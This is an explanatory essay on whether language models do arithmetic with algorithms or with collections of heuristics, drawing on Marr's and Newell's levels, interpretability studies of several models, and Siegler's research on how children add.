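However, these arguments don't rule out an algorithmic level. Rumelhart and McClelland put their own networks at that level, and Smolensky placed his units between neurons and concepts. In a theory of the brain, the units are an abstraction from biology, but in a transformer they are the numbers that the hardware computes, so the level that Smolensky considered exact is the level of the tensor operations. His argument therefore implies that any description of a language model above that level is approximate, though some could still be very good.

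Researchers can measure how well an algorithmic description fits a model. In the modular addition networks, the part of the output that the cosine formula leaves out is mostly noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, what the description leaves out matters more, because the model adds less accurately with only the 28 addition neurons in layer 18.

How much an approximation may omit depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Reproducing every logit to six decimal places may require a description nearly as long as the weights, but a much shorter one may be enough to predict which answer gets the highest logit. An inexact description can still describe something real, as Newtonian mechanics does with the orbits of planets.

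Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt an argument from the philosophy of science. A scientific theory that keeps making accurate new predictions probably captures something about how the world works, because otherwise its success would be a remarkable coincidence. Likewise, a network that succeeds on new inputs has probably learned some of the structure of its task. This is a good argument that networks have learned such structure, but not that people can describe it briefly or understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can, but don't argue for it.

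To refute the view that there is no algorithmic level above the tensor operations, researchers would need a short description that predicts the model's internal values at each stage. The model would have to give the same answers when they replaced the real values with the predicted ones, on inputs they had not used to build the description. Descriptions of the modular addition networks come close to passing this test. The view would gain support if every increase in accuracy required a much longer description, until the description was about as long as the weights. Researchers have not shown either result for arithmetic in general-purpose models.

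### Newell's levels and Marr's

Part of the disagreement comes from two ideas of what a level is. The computer scientist Allen Newell set out a stricter one than Marr's in 1982. He started from computers, which engineers build in layers:

| Level | What it consists of | What determines the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Electrons and magnetic materials | Physics |
| Circuit | Voltages and currents | Laws of electrical circuits |
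| Logic | Bits | Gates and registers |
| Program, or symbol | Symbols and expressions | Instructions |
| Knowledge | Knowledge and goals | Choosing actions that should achieve the goals |

At every level below the top one, the current state and the rules of that level determine what happens next. A programmer who knows that a program is about to add 36 and 59 can predict 95 without knowing any voltages. Newell accepted that the top level, the knowledge level, was less complete, because what someone wants and believes is often consistent with several actions.

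Marr's levels are three kinds of question about one system. Newell's device, circuit and logic levels all fall under Marr's implementation level, and his program level corresponds roughly to Marr's algorithmic level. The highest levels differ more, since Marr's computational level describes a problem and Newell's knowledge level describes an agent with goals. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) considers the usual division into three levels promising but misleading. Newell's list shows one difficulty with that division, which is that there can be several levels of organisation between a problem and the physics.

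For language models, the important difference is that Newell regarded his levels as real features of a machine, which engineers work hard to build in. For example, if 1 volt stands for "true" and a gate receives 0.9 volts, it still outputs 1 volt. This removes the small error, so nobody working with bits has to know about it.

Transformers have no general safeguard of this kind. If a feature is at 0.9 of its usual strength, it adds 0.9 of its usual contribution to the residual stream, and later layers can respond to the difference. In Wen and colleagues' account of how Qwen3-4B does addition, carry estimates of 0.60 and 0.98 both mean "no carry", but the model makes far more mistakes when the estimate is near 0.98. Someone who knew only whether there was a carry could not predict the difference in errors.

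Qwen3-4B therefore seems to have no level, in Newell's sense, at which the states are simply "carry" and "no carry". But a description with a continuous estimate and some noise predicts the errors fairly well, and it still specifies what the model represents and what it does with the representation. So a model can lack the self-contained program level that Newell requires and still have an algorithmic level in Marr's sense.

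### Heuristics as the steps of an algorithm

A collection of heuristics can arguably count as an algorithm, because combining them by weighted vote is as definite a procedure as carrying a 1 in addition. Heuristic neurons respond to representations, such as the approximate size of a result, and the procedure is no less an algorithm because many of them respond at once.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose a compatible view in which symbolic rules, such as those of grammar or logic, describe the abstract problem that people and models have to solve. The processes inside a neural network belong at the algorithmic level and approximate the solution. On this account, the laws of arithmetic explain why 95 is the right answer to 36 + 59, and the algorithmic level covers how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets there, using last digits and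 size estimates. Griffiths and colleagues leave open how far networks implement traditional symbolic systems internally, but expect the answer to lie somewhere between fully and not at all.

Queloz and Beckmann defend the view in the most detail. They call language models "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. They compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every day, where each day represents a layer. The day's jurors read the notes on a shared table (the residual stream), add their own and leave, and the jury on the last day must give one verdict. Some jurors are experts, others rely on superficial impressions, and no one directs them.

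They distinguish two ways this can happen. Several mechanisms may each supply part of an answer, as the last-digit and size pathways do in Haiku. Or each may be able to do the whole task, so that if one is removed another takes over, as with GPT-2's many circuits for the same name task. The two can also combine, with alternative groups of mechanisms whose members all depend on one another.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore argue that it is risky to doubt a language model's understanding because it uses a crude rule, since the rule may be one part of a sound method. They call this mistake the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". A teacher has good reason to doubt that a pupil understands word problems if the pupil adds whenever a problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less". But while "near 92" would be a poor method of addition by itself, it is enough for Haiku to find the sum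 once another pathway has supplied the last digit.

Their main example outside arithmetic is a medical case that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and the model has to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The attribution graph ran through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that fits all the symptoms, so the choice appears to rest on more than words that often occur together. Other features represented disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, another possible diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first choice changed to decreased appetite, which fits that other diagnosis.

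In this case, too, the model combines competing pieces of evidence, and its answer depends on a representation of the intermediate diagnosis. This shows that a mixture of mechanisms can include organised steps, but we can't tell how often it does from one prompt, especially one from the minority for which the method gave a satisfying explanation.

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz have changed their emphasis somewhat. In 2025, they distinguished three kinds of understanding. A model could have concepts, such as a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in any language. It could connect concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. At the highest level, it could replace many memorised facts with a compact circuit for the principle behind them. They accepted then that heuristics exist alongside such circuits, and in their later account heuristics can be part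 of what makes the model's method sound.

"Sound" is a weaker requirement than "compact", though. Queloz and Beckmann define soundness relative to a task and a range of cases, and allow it to come in degrees. Haiku's method can therefore be sound for two-digit sums without being a short general procedure. They are less careful about Llama-3.1-8B, describing the 28 neurons as implementing a truly general and reliable algorithm. But those neurons don't account for large numbers, and the model often gets month questions wrong when the sum goes past the end of the year.

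Any computation can be described as simple rules that feed into other simple rules, if there is no limit on the number of rules. A stronger version of the heuristics view, on which everything a neural network does comes from such rules, therefore doesn't distinguish heuristics from algorithms. An ordinary computer consists of logic gates that each follow a simple rule, but someone who knew every gate's rule still couldn't tell from that whether the computer was sorting a list or playing chess. A network that ran the school method of addition exactly would also count as a collection of simple rules.

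The claim needs limits to be testable. Researchers could specify how many rules the description may contain, how many earlier rules each one may depend on, and how much of the model's behaviour the rules together must reproduce. Singh and colleagues took a step towards this by replacing many of Othello-GPT's neurons with small decision trees.

The corresponding test for arithmetic would replace the activations of all the heuristic neurons with the values predicted from their labels. If Llama 3 8B then failed on most sums, the labels would be missing something essential, and the bag of heuristics would not be a satisfactory account of the model's algorithm. The ablation experiments can't settle this, because they show only that the model needs the labelled neurons. It could need them even if the labels left out their most important features.

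### A compact algorithm under many labels

The title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is a stronger claim than Nikankin and colleagues make in the text. To conclude from their evidence that the model has no algorithm, one has to assume that the only alternative to a collection of heuristics is the school method or something equally recognisable.

The modular addition networks and the binary adder that handles all its carries at once show that this assumption is false. Together with the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, they are the best argument that some apparent bags of heuristics are compact algorithms described in too much detail.

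Vafa and colleagues made a similar mistake about a transformer they trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. It almost always predicted legal turns, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, and it did much worse when forced to take detours. They concluded that it was far from recovering the true street map. According to Queloz and Beckmann, later work with a colleague found an accurate map in the network's activations. The errors arose because the network marked the taxi's position on the map too weakly when the trip was unusual, so noise could make another intersection look like the current one.

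A model can make mistakes even when it has a general procedure, because the procedure may get poor input or other mechanisms may outweigh it. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment on balancing parentheses in which strengthening a model's reliable mechanisms raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. They also cite a circuit that correctly distinguishes logically valid arguments from invalid ones, but has a weaker effect than other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible.

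Yet this defence could excuse any failure, because a supporter can credit the compact algorithm whenever a model gets a sum right and blame interference whenever it doesn't. Since nobody can search every possible description, a supporter can also always reply that the right one is still to be found. The claim is worth taking seriously for a particular model only if someone proposes a rule and draws predictions from it.

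Some errors make a compact rule less likely. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. The accuracy of a counting procedure would not depend on how common the answer is. GPT-4 also decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely series of words.

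A preference for common answers could still come from a later step that distorts the output of an exact procedure. Researchers have to examine the model's internal states to find out. If the model first counted exactly, the correct count of 29 should be present before the preference takes effect, and blocking the preference should restore the right answer. If the internal count was already closer to 30, the error would be in the counting itself.

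A more direct test is to build new neurons from the proposed rule. In a modular addition network, other neurons that followed the same rule would give the same total. In a language model, replacing a group of addition neurons with new ones would show whether the rule is enough. If only the original neurons worked, each with its own exceptions, the claim of a compact algorithm would fail for that step. The rule would also have to work on inputs that weren't used to find it, such as larger numbers.

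### How children add

Human arithmetic is a useful comparison because psychologists describe it at the algorithmic level even though people use a mixture of methods. By the 1980s, a standard theory held that young schoolchildren add by counting on from the larger number. For 3 + 6, a child starts at 6 and counts 7, 8, 9. The evidence was that children took steadily longer as the smaller number, which is the number of counts, increased.

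The psychologist Robert Siegler tested this in 1987 with children from kindergarten to second grade. He timed their answers and asked after each sum how they had worked it out. Averaged over all the sums, the times rose with the smaller number as before. But the children reported counting on from the larger number only 36% of the time. They said they had remembered the answer 35% of the time, counted both numbers from the beginning 8% of the time, and broken the sum into easier ones 7% of the time, for instance by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. On the remaining 14%, they guessed or gave no answer.

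The timings supported what the children said. The smaller number explained 86% of the variance in their times when they reported counting on, but less than 40% when they reported any other method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying a 1 failed the corresponding check, because the model's attribution graph showed no carry.

Averages can hide such a mixture completely. Suppose that a child remembers half the answers, which always takes 2 seconds, and counts for the other half, which takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per count. If the smaller number is $n$, the average time is

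$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\,(2+n)=2+\tfrac{n}{2}.$$

A child who always counts, but twice as fast, would produce the same result. Researchers who average a model's activations or accuracy over thousands of sums face the same problem if the model uses different mechanisms for different sums.

Psychologists responded to Siegler's results by describing several procedures for addition and looking for the rule by which children choose among them, rather than concluding that children have no algorithm. In a model that Siegler and Jeff Shrager had published in 1984, each sum is associated with several possible answers, some more strongly than others. If a child finds an answer with a strong enough association, the child states it. Otherwise, the child uses a slower method such as counting. Adults don't follow rules perfectly either. Griffiths and colleagues note that people, like language models,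 judge logical arguments less accurately when their knowledge of the world interferes.

The comparison supports the view that a mixture of methods can be described at the algorithmic level, but it doesn't show that a bag of heuristics works the way a child does. A child usually uses one method at a time, and either counting or breaking up a sum would give the right answer by itself, whereas neither of Haiku's pathways would be enough alone. The closest human parallel may be the single step of remembering an answer. On Siegler and Shrager's account, several possible answers have different strengths in memory, and the child usually gives the strongest one.
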